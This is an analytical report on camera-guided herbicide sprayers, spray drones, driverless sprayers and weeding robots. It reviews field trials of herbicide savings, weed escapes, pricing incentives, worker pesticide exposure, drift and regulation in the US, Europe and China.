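Iowa State University tested a two-tank See & Spray on five soybean fields, 415 acres in all, in 2024. The machine saved 90.6%, 87.6%, 87.2%, 71.2% and 43.9% of the herbicide in the post-emergence spray, which is applied after the crop comes up. Iowa State University Extension attributes the differences to weeds. In the field with the smallest saving, heavy spring rain had weakened the residual herbicide, and there were so many weeds that a grower would normally have sprayed the whole field. The average saving was 76%, which Deere has quoted in its publicity. That figure comes from one spray in one wet spring, with no fully sprayed strips alongside for comparison.

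*Targeted weed management with precision sprayers in corn and soybean* (Leise, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of two sprayers in Nebraska. In 2022, a sprayer from the Israeli company Greeneye saved 87–94% of the herbicide in corn that had received a residual herbicide at planting. In 2023, See & Spray saved no more than 5% in soybean that had received no residual herbicide. In both years, targeted spraying controlled weeds about as well as broadcasting did. The crop, machine and year also differed between the tests, so the missing residual herbicide may not explain the whole gap in savings, but the researchers attribute most of it to the number of weeds.

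The 87–94% saving also applies to only one of the Greeneye machine's two tanks. The other tank broadcast a different herbicide mix over the whole plot at both sprays. That mix alone controlled 93% of the Palmer amaranth and 77% of the giant foxtail, the two main weeds, which left far fewer weeds for the targeted spray and made the large saving possible. Adding the targeted spray raised control to 99% and 94%.

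Savings were also small when the seed company Beck's tested two targeted systems on soybean in 2025, in fields with moderate to heavy weeds. Both systems still sprayed 90–91% of the field, according to *Soybean Targeted Spray Technology Study* (2025), a summary by the machinery dealer Koenig Equipment. Compared with broadcasting, See & Spray saved $2.21 an acre on herbicide, while the other system, SmartScript Weeds, added $1.56 an acre. Yields were about the same as with broadcasting. A dealer has little reason to understate the savings, so the result is a useful check on Deere's average.

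Field size also affects the savings. John Wallace, a weed scientist at Penn State University, collected spray records from about 75 Pennsylvania fields whose owners had adopted the technology early. The machines sprayed a larger share of the area in smaller fields. Temple explains in *Targeted-Spray Technology Tradeoffs and Patterns* that this is because weeds are thickest at the edges and a small field has more edge for its area. Pennsylvania fields are often only 14 or 15 acres. Farms in much of Asia and Africa are even smaller, so savings there could be lower still, but all of these trials took place in the United States.

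There is less evidence for other machines. One Smart Spray is a joint venture of the chemical company BASF and the engineering company Bosch. Researchers tested its sprayer in Kansas in 2022 and 2023 and in Illinois in 2023, and found that it lowered herbicide costs without weakening weed control (Weed Science Society of America, *Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI's Cost-Cutting Capabilities*, 2026). The society's announcement doesn't include a percentage. In November 2026, the tractor maker Kubota invested in Kilter, a Norwegian company that makes a herbicide robot called the AX-1 (Hill, *Kubota backs high-precision robotic herbicide applicator*, 2026). The investment shows commercial interest, but it is not evidence that the robot saves herbicide.

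The Swiss company Ecorobotix makes a sprayer called the ARA, which treats squares only 2.4 inches across. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison measured herbicide savings of 64–83% after a strong herbicide programme at planting, according to GROW's *Ultra-Precise Target Sprayers Could Offer Future with More Herbicide Options*. They reached 83% by switching on a safety zone that keeps spray away from the crop. Part of the extra saving therefore came from not spraying weeds in the crop row, which survived and would have needed some other treatment. The University of Nebraska was also testing the ARA in the summer of 2026, according to Jhala's *Nebraska Extension Field Day Features Innovative Weed Management Research* (2026).

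The largest savings in these trials followed a residual herbicide that had worked well. A grower who drops the residual to cut chemical use therefore loses much of the camera's benefit and some of the crop. University of Nebraska trials in 2025 compared three programmes, all with targeted spraying after the crop was up. With residuals both at planting and later, 94% of weeds in corn were controlled after 30 days and the yield was 278 bushels an acre. With a residual only at planting, control was 82% and the yield was 269 bushels. With no residual, control was 60% and the yield was 260 bushels. Soybean yields fell in the same order, from 76 to 70 to 63 bushels.

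Those numbers come from *Dual-Line Precision Spraying Proven Most Agronomically Sound in UNL 2025 Field Trials* (2026), an unsigned article that concludes growers should buy a sprayer with two separate lines. Greeneye sells one, and a profile of the company by the farm reporter Sindelar uses the same trials. The results are good evidence for residual herbicides but weaker evidence for the dual-line sprayer, because a grower with a single-line sprayer can apply the same programme in two passes.

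### Three years in an Arkansas soybean field

Most of these trials lasted one season, which is too short to show what happens to the weeds a camera misses. Avent and colleagues ran theirs for three, from 2022 to 2024, at a research station in Keiser, Arkansas. They compared three treatments on six plots each and kept each plot under the same treatment every year. All the plots got the same herbicides at the same rates, starting with a broadcast spray at planting. The two later sprays were broadcast, targeted on the highest sensitivity setting, or targeted on the lowest. These later sprays contained both residual and non-residual herbicides, so the targeted plots imitated what a grower with a single-tank machine might do.

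The researchers dyed the spray blue to count the weeds it missed. At the start and end of the experiment, they also took soil from every plot to a greenhouse and counted the seedlings that came up, as a measure of the seed in the ground. The main weed was Palmer amaranth, a pigweed that can produce hundreds of thousands of seeds per plant and has evolved resistance to many herbicides.

The paper's abstract reports that targeting reduced the area sprayed by 20% to 90%, then gives averages for the first of the two later sprays of 41.3% at the lowest sensitivity and 57.9% at the highest. Although these averages follow a range of reductions, they must be the share of the field that the machine sprayed, because the body of the paper treats the lower number as the advantage. The lowest sensitivity therefore saved about 59% at that spray and the highest about 42%. At the next spray, both saved about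 half. Lovett, writing for the university, reports 43–59% less herbicide, which fits this reading.

The highest sensitivity setting cut the season's total active ingredient by about 39%, and the lowest cut it by about 48%. These cuts are much larger than the 20% calculated earlier because the researchers also used targeted spraying for the residual herbicides. The university's weed scientists advise growers to broadcast residuals, and a grower who did so at the highest sensitivity would have cut the season's total by only about 18%.

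At the lowest sensitivity, weed density averaged over the two sprays rose from 867 plants per hectare in the first year to 2,870 in the second and 11,300 in the third, an average increase of 262% a year. In the other two treatments it rose by about 67% a year, which was not statistically significant. At harvest, 1,380 Palmer amaranth plants per hectare had survived to set seed at the lowest setting, compared with 343 at the highest and 268 with broadcasting. By the end of the study, the greenhouse count had risen by 2,246 seedlings per square metre at the lowest setting, 1,077 at the highest and 783 with broadcasting.

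Seed may have spread between neighbouring plots, because they were less than eight metres wide and the researchers did not stop chaff from blowing out of the combine. That would have made the treatments look more alike than they were, so the lowest setting may have done worse than these counts suggest. Spread seed could also explain some of the increase in the broadcast plots.

Over three years, the plots sprayed at the lowest sensitivity had the most weeds but also the highest yields, at 4,480 kilograms of soybeans per hectare, compared with 4,350 at the highest sensitivity and 4,220 with broadcasting. The researchers suggest that soybean plants use energy to break down herbicide and grow better when less of it lands on them, though they consider the result hard to explain. The lowest setting also cost the least, at $118.57 per hectare for the two later sprays, compared with $140.89 for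 the highest and $227.22 for broadcasting.

The study covered one site, with tilled and irrigated soil and a strong residual herbicide applied at planting. The United Soybean Board and Blue River Technology, the Deere subsidiary that developed See & Spray, helped fund it. The funding is a reason for some caution about the savings, but little reason to doubt the weed counts, which were unfavourable to the product.

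### How missed weeds can raise herbicide use later

Jason Norsworthy, who led the Arkansas research, told Lovett that at a low sensitivity the machine sprays only the larger weeds. By the next spray, the small pigweeds it missed have grown too big for the herbicide to kill. They set seed, and more weeds come up the following year. The camera then detects more weeds and the nozzles open more often, so the herbicide saving shrinks even if the grower never changes the settings. Avent and colleagues expected this but could not show it in three seasons.

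The grower may also have to spray again, which would reduce the herbicide saving. At the lowest sensitivity, the Arkansas machine sprayed about 41% of the field in one pass and 48% in the other. That adds up to 0.89 of a full-field spray, compared with two for ordinary broadcasting, a saving of about 55%. If surviving weeds forced the grower to broadcast one more spray of similar strength, the total would rise to 1.89 and the saving would fall to about 5%. A second extra spray would bring herbicide use well above that of ordinary broadcasting.

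Herbicide resistance could prolong the increase. The more weeds are treated with a herbicide, the more likely one of them carries a gene for surviving it, and a survivor can pass that gene to a very large number of offspring. Growers then need additional or more expensive products. One Palmer amaranth population in Arkansas already resists seven groups of post-emergence herbicides, each of which works differently. The university estimated that misuse of the technology could cost the state's growers more than $60 million a year in extra spraying or faster resistance.

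Wallace's trials in Pennsylvania suggest that the risk depends on the kind of weeds in the field. He also used the lowest sensitivity, and the machine sprayed only about 10% of the area. It hit 83% of the weeds, compared with 97% in the broadcast strips. Temple reports that more weeds escaped in the targeted strips, but most stayed under the crop, grew only two to four inches tall and produced only some seed. Those fields had mixed weeds that many products can still kill. A few survivors may be acceptable there, but probably not in a field with resistant Palmer amaranth.

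Norsworthy recommends the high setting in most cases. In the Arkansas plots it controlled weeds about as well as broadcast spraying while spraying roughly half the field. The lower setting is riskier, but it brought an immediate further saving of $22 per hectare across the two sprays.

### What the subscription rewards

John Deere charges for See & Spray by the area it leaves unsprayed. In a growing crop, the fee is $5 per unsprayed acre, or $12.36 per hectare. If the machine sprays 40% of a hectare, the grower pays $7.41 for the other 60%. Ladd said in John Deere's announcement that growers don't pay if the system doesn't save them money.

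A grower pays no fee when the machine sprays everything, but has still paid for the cameras. Whether the cameras save money, and so give growers a financial incentive to use less herbicide, depends on the herbicide's price. The products in the first post-emergence spray in Arkansas cost about $107 per hectare, so the fee is only 12% of what the grower saves on unsprayed ground. Glyphosate alone cost $15.49, and the fee would be 80% of that, leaving a saving of about $3 per hectare. Avent and colleagues estimate that a sprayer with a $40,000 camera upgrade also costs about $5 more per hectare to own and run than a broadcast sprayer. A grower who sprayed only glyphosate would therefore lose money by targeting it, even in a field with almost no weeds.

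Deere also charges the same fee for unsprayed ground whether the soil is bare or the system missed a weed. In a given season, Deere earns more when the system sprays less, and so does the grower if the herbicide mixture is expensive. The damage from missed weeds comes later, and some of it falls on neighbours when resistant weeds spread. Deere does have a longer-term reason to control weeds, because a customer whose fields fill with pigweed may stop using the system.

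For 2026 Deere added an unlimited annual licence for farms that use the system heavily. Because the price is fixed, Deere's income from the licence doesn't depend on how much land goes unsprayed. Growers also keep the whole saving on each additional acre, which makes it more worthwhile to spot-spray cheap herbicides.

### Toxicity, runoff and exposure

Using less herbicide should reduce harm if everything else stays the same, but the trials measured area sprayed, weeds, yields and costs. None reported how much herbicide ran off the field, drifted or reached farm workers.

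The weight of herbicide used is a poor guide to its toxicity. In the Arkansas programme, paraquat made up only 12% of the season's active ingredient, but it is by far the most dangerous of the herbicides to people, and a single mouthful can kill. Every plot received the full dose at planting, regardless of any later camera-guided spraying. Targeting can also change which products farmers choose. GROW, a network of American weed scientists, reports that very precise sprayers could allow growers of non-GMO soybeans to use herbicides that would otherwise kill the crop, if regulators and manufacturers changed the labels. Growers might use these herbicides in place of worse ones or in addition to what they already spray. Judging the effect requires weighting each product by its toxicity rather than only counting gallons or acres.

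Deere is extending camera-guided spraying to other chemicals. Its second-generation system can vary the dose of fungicide with the amount of living plant material it detects, product manager Zach Becker told AgriNews (*Deere highlights updated sprayer technology*, 2026). It can apply less where drought or standing water has thinned the crop and more where the crop is thick, so total fungicide use could rise or fall.

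Runoff depends on which herbicides a grower cuts and when it rains. Residual herbicides have to stay in the soil for weeks to work, which gives rain more time to wash them away. Growers who follow the universities' advice still apply them to the whole field, so targeting only the non-residual products would leave the runoff of residuals almost unchanged. Targeting the residuals too would reduce it, but in Arkansas, doing this at a low sensitivity let more weeds emerge.

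Drift should also fall when fewer nozzles are open, though perhaps not in proportion. Targeted sprayers need specific nozzles, and if these produce finer droplets than the ones they replace, more of each gallon can blow away. The Ecorobotix machine sprays under a hood, which limits drift more directly. But GROW notes that the hood also allows farmers to spray in windier weather.

US regulators already give growers credit for targeted spraying. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can require growers who use certain herbicides to earn a number of points for measures that protect endangered species. According to Avent and colleagues, both of the sensitivity settings they tested saved enough to earn two points. This gives growers a reason to adopt the technology even where the herbicide is cheap. But the credit depends on the area left unsprayed, so growers can earn it even if the machine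 misses weeds.

For workers, the most likely benefit is fewer refills. If a tank covers twice as many acres, the person who fills it handles concentrated herbicide half as often for that spray. But the concentrate is just as strong, and the camera doesn't protect that person from splashes. A grower with a single-tank machine who applies residual herbicide in a separate pass also has to fill the tank for that pass.

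## Do spray drones and driverless sprayers protect the people who handle pesticides?

Drones and driverless sprayers keep the applicator away from the spray. A worker who switches from a backpack sprayer to operating a drone probably absorbs far less pesticide. The people who mix the product, fill the tank and clean the machine benefit much less. In a Spanish vineyard, the workers who filled a drone absorbed more pesticide than regulators' models predict. Measurements on French apple farms suggest that about half of a tractor driver's exposure would remain if the tractor drove itself. Field workers who enter the crop afterwards may get no added protection.

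### A day's spraying, task by task

With a backpack sprayer, one person usually measures out the concentrate, fills the tank, carries it through the crop and brushes against leaves that are still wet. A tractor carries the liquid for the driver, and a closed cab keeps most of the spray off them. A drone lets the pilot stand at the edge of the field, but its tank is small, so somebody has to refill it all day. A driverless ground sprayer can carry a much larger tank and has nobody on board.

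| Task | Backpack sprayer | Tractor with cab | Spray drone | Driverless ground sprayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing and loading | Many small fillings | Fewer, larger fillings | Many fillings with a strong mix | Fewer, larger fillings |
| Applying | The worker walks beside the spray | The cab blocks most of it | The pilot stands at a distance | Nobody is on board |
| Batteries and faults | Little extra contact | The driver may get out to clear a nozzle | The crew handles a contaminated frame all day | Someone may have to walk into a wet row |
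| Cleaning | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Later work in the crop | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Workers who refill a spray drone or change its battery may be exposed to pesticide residue on its frame. Sánchez-Fernández, Díaz-García and colleagues (2025), in *Dermal Exposure of Operators, Bystanders and Residents Derived from Unmanned Aerial Spraying*, describe a drone with a ten-litre tank that covered one hectare per filling. Each hectare took about ten minutes of flying, and a battery lasted 14 minutes with a full load, so somebody had to touch the machine roughly every ten minutes. The frame is likely to be contaminated because vortices from the rotors can carry droplets back onto it. The paper cites one study that found the most residue on the drone's arms after it sprayed almonds, and another that found more residue on a drone than on a conventional orchard sprayer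 after spraying apples.

### Drones compared with backpack sprayers

The largest measured benefit comes from a eucalyptus plantation in Brazil. *Droplet distribution and mitigation of occupational exposure risk in eucalyptus sprout eradication* (Ribeiro, da Vitória and colleagues, 2025) compared a DJI Agras T40 drone with an electric backpack sprayer for treating shoots regrowing from stumps. The researchers sprayed blue dye in place of herbicide. An experienced worker walked between the rows with the backpack, moving the lance up and down over shoots nearly three metres tall. During the drone test, two volunteers stood 15 metres from the end of the flight path. Everyone wore disposable coveralls, gloves and a mask, which the researchers later washed to recover the dye.

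The backpack worker's clothing collected about 0.54 microlitres of spray per square centimetre, added up over all parts of the body. The highest total for the drone was 0.0034, about 160 times less, and occurred with its finest droplets. With its coarsest droplets, the instrument detected no dye on the volunteers.

With real herbicide, the gap would shrink from 160-fold to about 19-fold. Both machines sprayed liquid with the same concentration of dye, but the backpack applied about 100 litres per hectare and the drone only 12. To deliver the same dose of herbicide, the drone's liquid would have to be about eight times as strong, which would make every droplet that reached a person stronger too.

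A 19-fold reduction would still be very large, though it is based on one backpack worker doing an unusually messy job. The trial is good evidence about exposure while standing near a drone, but it provides no evidence about exposure during mixing, loading or cleaning, because the volunteers did none of that work.

Backpack users have the most to gain because their exposure is so high. Thouvenin (2024) measured people spraying fungicide in French vineyards with motorised backpack mist blowers. About a quarter of them got more than 49 mg on their skin for every kilogram of active ingredient they applied. French apple growers with tractors (measurements below) had a median exposure of 4.25 mg over a day of mixing and spraying, and they typically applied between 1.4 and 10 kg. Per kilogram, the backpack users' exposure was probably more than ten times as high.

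A drone also spares workers from carrying a heavy tank on their backs, a particular relief on steep ground. These benefits may be greatest in East Asia, where many farmers still used older equipment when drones arrived. China had fewer than 1,000 spray drones in 2014 and 106,000 by the end of 2020, according to *Characteristics of unmanned aerial spraying systems and related spray drift* (Chen, Douzals and colleagues, 2022).

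### The workers who fill the drone

Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues measured the exposure that the Brazilian trial left out. They studied three days of drone spraying in a commercial vineyard near Cádiz in the summer of 2022, with eight hectares sprayed and eight loadings each day. A pilot flew the drone, and an auxiliary operator mixed the insecticide, filled the tank, changed the batteries and cleaned the pump. The auxiliary operator wore a coverall to measure potential dermal exposure and cotton clothes underneath to measure actual dermal exposure. Both workers also wore cotton gloves under or in place of protective ones. The six operators reported in the paper seem to have been three people, since the same pilot flew every day and two others shared the auxiliary job.

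The pilot took up much less pesticide than regulators' models predict for someone spraying with a tractor, a backpack or a hand-held lance. The auxiliary operators took up much more than the models predict for these methods or for crewed aircraft. The comparison is per kilogram of active ingredient, so a tractor crew that covers more ground in a day could take up more in total than a drone crew.

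The researchers attribute the high exposure to frequent loading and the strength of the mix. They also suspect that purging the pump contributed, because the drone's nozzles point down towards the worker's legs. The hands received the most pesticide, though three days of measurements were too few to show a statistically significant difference between parts of the body.

Even the pilot's exposure may have come from handling equipment. It was highest on the hands, followed by the torso, where the remote control hung from the pilot's neck. The researchers suspect that pesticide got onto the control while the crew handled the drone, but they did not test it for residue. If they are right, a washable cover and a rule about gloves would prevent much of the pilot's small remaining exposure.

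Two of the paper's ten authors, Jorge Martínez-Guanter and Esther García-Montero, worked for Corteva, which makes the insecticide. A third, Maria del Carmen Márquez, worked for AEPLA, the Spanish pesticide industry's association. The industry has an interest in showing that drones are safe, so the unfavourable result for the auxiliary operators is more convincing than the favourable one for the pilot. The paper cites an earlier study that found drones significantly reduce operator exposure. Both studies could be right if their crews loaded the drones differently.

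### How much exposure comes from driving

Few researchers have measured how much pesticide tractor drivers are exposed to on ordinary working days. Bresson, Bureau and colleagues (2022), in *Pesticide Exposure in Fruit-Growers*, did so for 30 French apple growers in 2016 and 2017. They stuck patches on the growers' skin, gave them cotton gloves, and changed both between tasks to measure exposure from mixing and spraying separately. The growers used their own equipment and wore their usual protection.

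The growers' median exposure was 1.36 mg a day from mixing and loading and 1.27 mg from spraying. Mixing and loading took only about 15 minutes on average, compared with 77 minutes for spraying, so exposure per minute was roughly five times as high during mixing and loading. Twelve growers also cleaned their equipment. Their median exposure from cleaning was 0.75 mg, but one was exposed to 44 mg, about ten times a typical grower's exposure from a full day of mixing and spraying.

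A driverless sprayer would have removed the 1.27 mg of exposure from spraying but left the 1.36 mg, plus any exposure from cleaning. Spraying accounted for so little because 93% of the tractors had closed cabs. Drivers on farms like these are already fairly well protected, so a driverless machine would help them less than it would help drivers on open tractors.

European regulators use a model that gives a very different result. *Guidance on the assessment of exposure of operators, workers, residents and bystanders*, from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), has assessors estimate exposure from mixing and loading separately from exposure during application, then add the two. The estimates come from the Agricultural Operator Exposure Model, which is based on 34 studies by the pesticide industry. Bresson and colleagues ran the model for one of their growers, who wore gloves and a mask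 to mix but only long work clothes to spray. The model predicted 0.367 mg from mixing and loading and 15.26 mg from application, about 40 times as much. If that were right, taking the driver off the tractor would remove 98% of the exposure instead of about half.

Across the group, the model's median estimate for application was ten times what the researchers measured. For mixing and loading, its estimates were too low in about 70% of cases. The model uses a figure of ten hectares treated per day, but these growers treated a median of five, and more of their tractors had cabs than those in the model's source studies. The model also overestimates how much gloves and work clothes protected people on these farms. Possible reasons include hot weather, which makes people sweat and take off protective gear, and the reuse of disposable gloves.

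These errors affect the Spanish results too, because Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues compared their crew with estimates from the same model. If the model overestimates what people take up while spraying, a drone pilot's advantage over a real tractor driver is smaller than it looks. If it underestimates what they take up while mixing and loading, part of the auxiliary operators' excess comes from the model rather than the drone. The model is even less accurate for backpack spraying, where Thouvenin measured only 2–5% of the exposure that EFSA's model predicted. A trial using the same dosimeters on a drone crew and a tractor crew in the same vineyard would be far more informative than another comparison with the model.

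### Driverless sprayers in orchards and greenhouses

GUSS, a driverless orchard sprayer from California, follows the tree rows while a person supervises it from a distance. *MARTS* (2026) presents a robot for spraying diseased tomato plants in greenhouses. Machines like these remove the same exposure as drones do, but they don't have a drone's small tank. The French figures give a rough idea of how much their operators benefit.

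The result depends on how many machines each person looks after. Suppose one worker supervises two driverless sprayers and fills both tanks, and that exposure rises in line with the number of fillings. That worker would be exposed to 2.72 mg a day from mixing and loading, compared with about 2.63 mg for a worker who mixed for one tractor and drove it. The farm's total exposure would fall by nearly half, with one worker instead of two, but the remaining worker would be no safer. With four sprayers to fill, that worker's exposure would be about twice what it was with the tractor. Farms could avoid this by sharing the filling among more workers, but then they would save less labour.

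The benefit per worker is probably larger in greenhouses, where people have often sprayed with hand-held equipment in an enclosed space and the heat discourages them from wearing protective clothing. Fernández del Olmo (2025) lists dense planting, tall crops, ventilation, sprayer pressure and the sprayer's tendency to leak among the conditions that affect exposure. A robot lets the worker stay outside during spraying, but someone still has to go in if a hose leaks or the robot gets stuck. If the greenhouse has not had time to air, that person could face much of the exposure the robot was meant to prevent.

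### Safer mixing and loading

Drone crews can reduce their exposure by changing how they fill the tank. Felkers, Kuster and colleagues (2024), in *Pesticide exposure of operators during mixing and loading a drone*, measured exposure separately for mixing the concentrated product and for transferring the diluted mix to the drone. Most of the exposure came from the concentrate. Bayer, another pesticide maker, holds the copyright to the paper. The Spanish crew mixed and loaded eight times a day, which may help explain its high exposure. A crew that mixes one large batch in the morning and pumps it into the drone through the day would handle concentrate only once.

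Most of the exposure in this work is to the hands. Felkers and colleagues put the share at 50–75%, and *Exposure and risk assessment for agricultural workers during chlorothalonil and flubendiamide treatments* found 82% among people mixing and loading for pepper fields. Gloves help a great deal if people wear them properly. The pepper study also cites earlier work with liquid products in which between 0.0007% and 0.59% of the active ingredient ended up on the worker, an 800-fold range. With a range that wide, one splash can expose a worker to more pesticide than weeks of careful pouring, and every extra filling is another chance of a splash.

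A closed transfer system is a more dependable remedy because the operator doesn't have to pour anything. Agrochemical companies tested three such systems in Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and France, using sugar alcohols in place of pesticide. In two of the systems, the operator turns the container upside down on a fitting that empties and rinses it. These two cut potential exposure by more than 95% compared with what the European model predicts for open pouring. The third, which draws the liquid up through a tube and has to be rinsed by hand, cut it by at least 70%.

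In the trial, one operator accidentally loosened a connector while turning the container to rinse it. His exposure was far higher than anyone else's with that type of system, though still well below the model's estimate for pouring. In earlier American tests, exposure was higher with tube systems than with open pouring, but most of those systems used returnable containers, which people often don't rinse, and many were not fully closed.

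If a closed transfer system really removed 95% of a French apple grower's exposure from mixing and loading, it would reduce the grower's total exposure by about 1.3 mg a day. That is as much as removing the driver would, and the grower could keep the same tractor. But the systems handle liquids, and 24 of the 30 growers were using granules. The companies also tested the systems on sprayer tanks of 1,000 and 5,000 litres, not on drones. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues still recommend closed transfer for drones, or interchangeable tanks that the crew can swap without pouring.

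### Why field workers may gain nothing

Removing the driver from a sprayer doesn't protect pickers, pruners and thinners, who touch the treated leaves hours or days later. Their exposure can match or exceed that of the people who mix, load and apply the pesticide, according to Abril Muñoz's 2017 article on workers entering treated crops, *Exposición a productos fitosanitarios durante la reentrada a cultivos tratados*.

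Risk assessors calculate workers' exposure from sprayed crops using the residue that rubs off the leaves, the leaf area a worker touches per hour, and the hours worked. *Cumulative risk assessment methodology applied to non-dietary exposures* lists these factors along with the crop and the dose. If half a microgram rubs off each square centimetre of leaf and a picker brushes against 3,000 square centimetres an hour, 12 mg would reach the picker's clothes and skin in eight hours. Applying the same dose by drone would not change these numbers much.

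HSE, the British regulator, makes the same assumption. Wilson's *Using Drones to Apply Plant Protection Products*, a presentation on HSE's work, states that the application method does not affect the exposure of workers who enter the crop. Trials at seven Canadian sites, reported in Bui's *Supporting Spray Drones for CP Applications* (2026), support this indirectly. They found no statistically significant difference in crop residue between drones and conventional ground sprayers, but they measured residue in the harvested crop, which is not quite the same as the residue that rubs off on workers' clothing.

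The estimates for field workers also rest on weak evidence. INSST, Spain's workplace safety institute, points out that EFSA's contact value for greenhouse vegetables comes from a single study. Less residue or less contact would help these workers, for example through a lower dose, a milder product or a longer wait before they go in. A robot that sprays only diseased plants could help because most of the leaves would stay clean.

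### Drift compared with other sprayers

Neighbours and workers in the next field benefit only if spray from the new machine drifts less than spray from the one it replaces. A drone's rotors push spray down towards the crop, but they also create vortices that spread fine droplets sideways. Chen and colleagues describe a problem that is hard to solve through design, because a drone carries so little liquid that it needs small droplets to cover the leaves, and small droplets drift further. On corn in the American Midwest, droplets from a drone averaged 112 to 179 micrometres across, compared with 303 to 423 from ground sprayers.

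The best evidence for open fields comes from ten trials that a task force of nine pesticide companies ran in seven countries in 2023 and 2024. A DJI T30 drone sprayed bare ground from three metres up, followed by a ground sprayer with its nozzles at half a metre. Bui, who works for Corteva and chairs the task force's administrative committee, reports that the drone's spray drifted more than US regulators assume for ground sprayers but less than they assume for aircraft. On average, 90% of the drift that reached the ground landed within 16 metres. Replacing a crewed aircraft with a drone should therefore reduce drift, but replacing an ordinary boom sprayer with one will probably increase it.

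Drones compare better with orchard sprayers, which use a fan to blow the liquid up and sideways into the trees. *Assessment of Drift and Deposition from UAV Sprayers in Super-High-Density Olive Orchards* (Sanchez, 2026), a summary of a doctoral thesis, compared a drone with a tractor-mounted mist blower in southern Spain. The distance within which 90% of the drift settled was about two and a half times as long with the mist blower as with the drone. But the drone left less pesticide on the trees, and most of it was at the top. Sanchez considers drones suitable mainly for baits and for systemic products, which spread inside the plant and so don't have to coat every leaf.

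In vineyards, spray from his drones drifted about as much as the European reference model predicts for aircraft. The band of spray was wider than the spacing of the vines, so a lot of it fell between the rows, and crosswinds pushed it off the intended line. These results are hard to reconcile with the vineyard study near Cádiz, on which he was also the lead author. In that study, the team placed three adult and three child mannequins five metres downwind of the vines and found less pesticide on them than the models predict for either ground or aircraft spraying. On one of the three days, there was too little to measure.

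Swiss researchers got a similar result in an orchard, where skin exposure on the mannequins was well below the reference value for tractor spraying, according to Agroscope's *Plant Protection Treatment by Drones*. Child-sized mannequins received a relatively large amount because drift was heaviest near the ground. Dubuis, Villars-Corbex and colleagues report related experiments in *Environmental, resident and bystander exposure from spraying applications with unmanned aerial vehicles*. They found that crosswind and droplet size affected drift more than nozzle type did, so spraying on a calm morning may protect neighbours more than buying a newer drone.

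Drones look good too easily when they are judged against official exposure estimates. *Proposals for new spray drift exposure values in orchards and vineyards* (2024) explains that the EU's estimates for people near these crops come from one 1987 study, which measured only at eight metres. In another experiment, bystanders received less than 1% of the exposure EFSA's model predicted. Conventional sprayers have also improved. An American comparison found that an orchard sprayer with several small fans drifted about 35% less than the standard design with one large fan. A drone can therefore expose bystanders to less spray than the official estimate and still drift more than a tractor sprayer a grower could buy today. Sanchez's olive trials are more persuasive because he tested both types of sprayer in the same orchard.

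### Rules in Europe, the United States and China

EU law bans spraying from aircraft and, according to Sanchez (2026), does not distinguish drones from conventional aerial sprayers. National authorities can grant exemptions if growers show a benefit. Spain has set its own requirements, and its health ministry's criteria for assessing exposure cover drones under aerial application (Secretaría de Estado de Sanidad, *Evaluación del riesgo por exposición a productos fitosanitarios*, 2025). France banned drone spraying after trials between 2018 and 2021 and then began to reconsider, partly because drones reduce operators' exposure. The ban protects neighbours from drift, but it also keeps people using backpack sprayers on slopes too steep for a tractor. Switzerland, which is outside the EU and has many steep vineyards, has authorised drone spraying since 2019.

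Britain allows drone spraying only under permits. According to Wilson, an operator needs permission from the aviation authority to fly, a limited permit from HSE to apply the pesticide and gather data, and another permit for each scheduled spraying job. HSE has no exposure model for drones, so it assesses the person filling the drone as if they were filling a backpack sprayer, and the pilot as if they were using an orchard sprayer. If the Spanish measurements are typical, this underestimates the exposure of the person filling the drone and greatly overestimates the pilot's.

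The United States allowed spray drones before anyone had collected this kind of data. The EPA let them spray under the aircraft instructions on existing pesticide labels, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *Global Pesticide Industry Drone Task Force Submits Drone Drift Study Data* (2025). The association represents operators of crewed aircraft, who compete with drones, but the task force's own programme confirms that data on workers are missing. The task force finished sending its drift results to regulators in February 2026. In March it was still analysing a survey of 250 American users about how they mix, load and clean, which can't show how much pesticide reaches anyone's skin. Bui cites an industry count of 16.4 million acres sprayed by drone in the United States in 2025, 59% more than the year before, and 1,710 approved operators, up from 40 in 2021.

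China has far more spray drones than the United States had when American use took off, and by 2020 China's drones were spraying a total of 64 million hectares a year. Yet Chen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, apart from the European ban on aerial spraying, no country had specific legislation on spray drift from drones.

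## Can weeding robots and fertiliser models cut pollution at its source?

Weeding robots can replace herbicide with blades or lasers, whereas drones and driverless sprayers only change how pesticide is applied. Replacing herbicide removes the hazard, which ranks highest in the hierarchy of controls, and leaves none to reach a stream. In vegetable trials, the robots often controlled weeds as well as herbicide did, with little or no damage to the crop. But they are slow, and they cost too much for the big field crops that use most of the herbicide. Models that predict how much nitrogen a crop needs could reduce pollution from fertiliser, which is a larger source than herbicide. In some trials, using them cut fertiliser use by about a third without lowering yields, but the last part of such a cut adds very little to farmers' profits.

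### How a machine finds and kills a weed

Hoeing between crop rows is easy to automate because the machine can follow the rows. Removing weeds within a row, right beside the crop, is much harder. The smart cultivators made by Stout and FarmWise use cameras and a trained model to locate each lettuce. A pair of knives opens as it passes the plant and closes in the gap before the next one, cutting whatever grows there. Driving faster leaves less time to steer the knives, so they miss more weeds and hit more crop plants.

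The FarmDroid FD20, a solar-powered Danish robot, can weed without a camera because it sows the crop itself. It uses satellite positioning to place each seed to within 8 mm, and later hoes everywhere else. Its makers first certified it as a driverless industrial truck, under a standard that limits its speed to 0.3 metres a second (Maritan, Spykman and colleagues, 2025, *An economic, environmental, and social analysis of autonomous mechanical weeding*).

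A laser weeder uses a model to identify each weed seedling and estimate the position of its growing point, a much smaller target. Software then aims the beam, correcting for the machine's movement, and a pulse heats the tissue until it dies. *A Review of Robotic Weeding Modalities for Site-Specific Weed Management* describes an experiment that used between 1.3 and 39.9 joules per weed. Broadleaf weeds died most easily when they had only their seed leaves, and many species grew back if they had four true leaves. A grower therefore has to treat each new flush of weeds soon after it appears.

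Electric weeders touch the plant with a high-voltage electrode. The current can damage roots as well as leaves, so the weeders suit larger weeds. However, they can set fire to dry plant residue.

### What the trials found

Growing Produce's *Auto Weeders Becoming Potent New Tools in Vegetable Fields* describes trials of the two smart cultivators in Californian lettuce. On commercial farms, the FarmWise Titan removed 32–69% of the weeds in the row and the Stout machine removed 53–99%. Hand crews then needed 4.6 to 8.6 hours an acre to finish weeding after the Stout machine, compared with 10.1 to 11.5 after a standard cultivator. On a weedier research plot, the time fell from 78.3 hours to 30.4. Neither machine reduced the lettuce yield. Less hand weeding also means less strain on workers' backs and joints.

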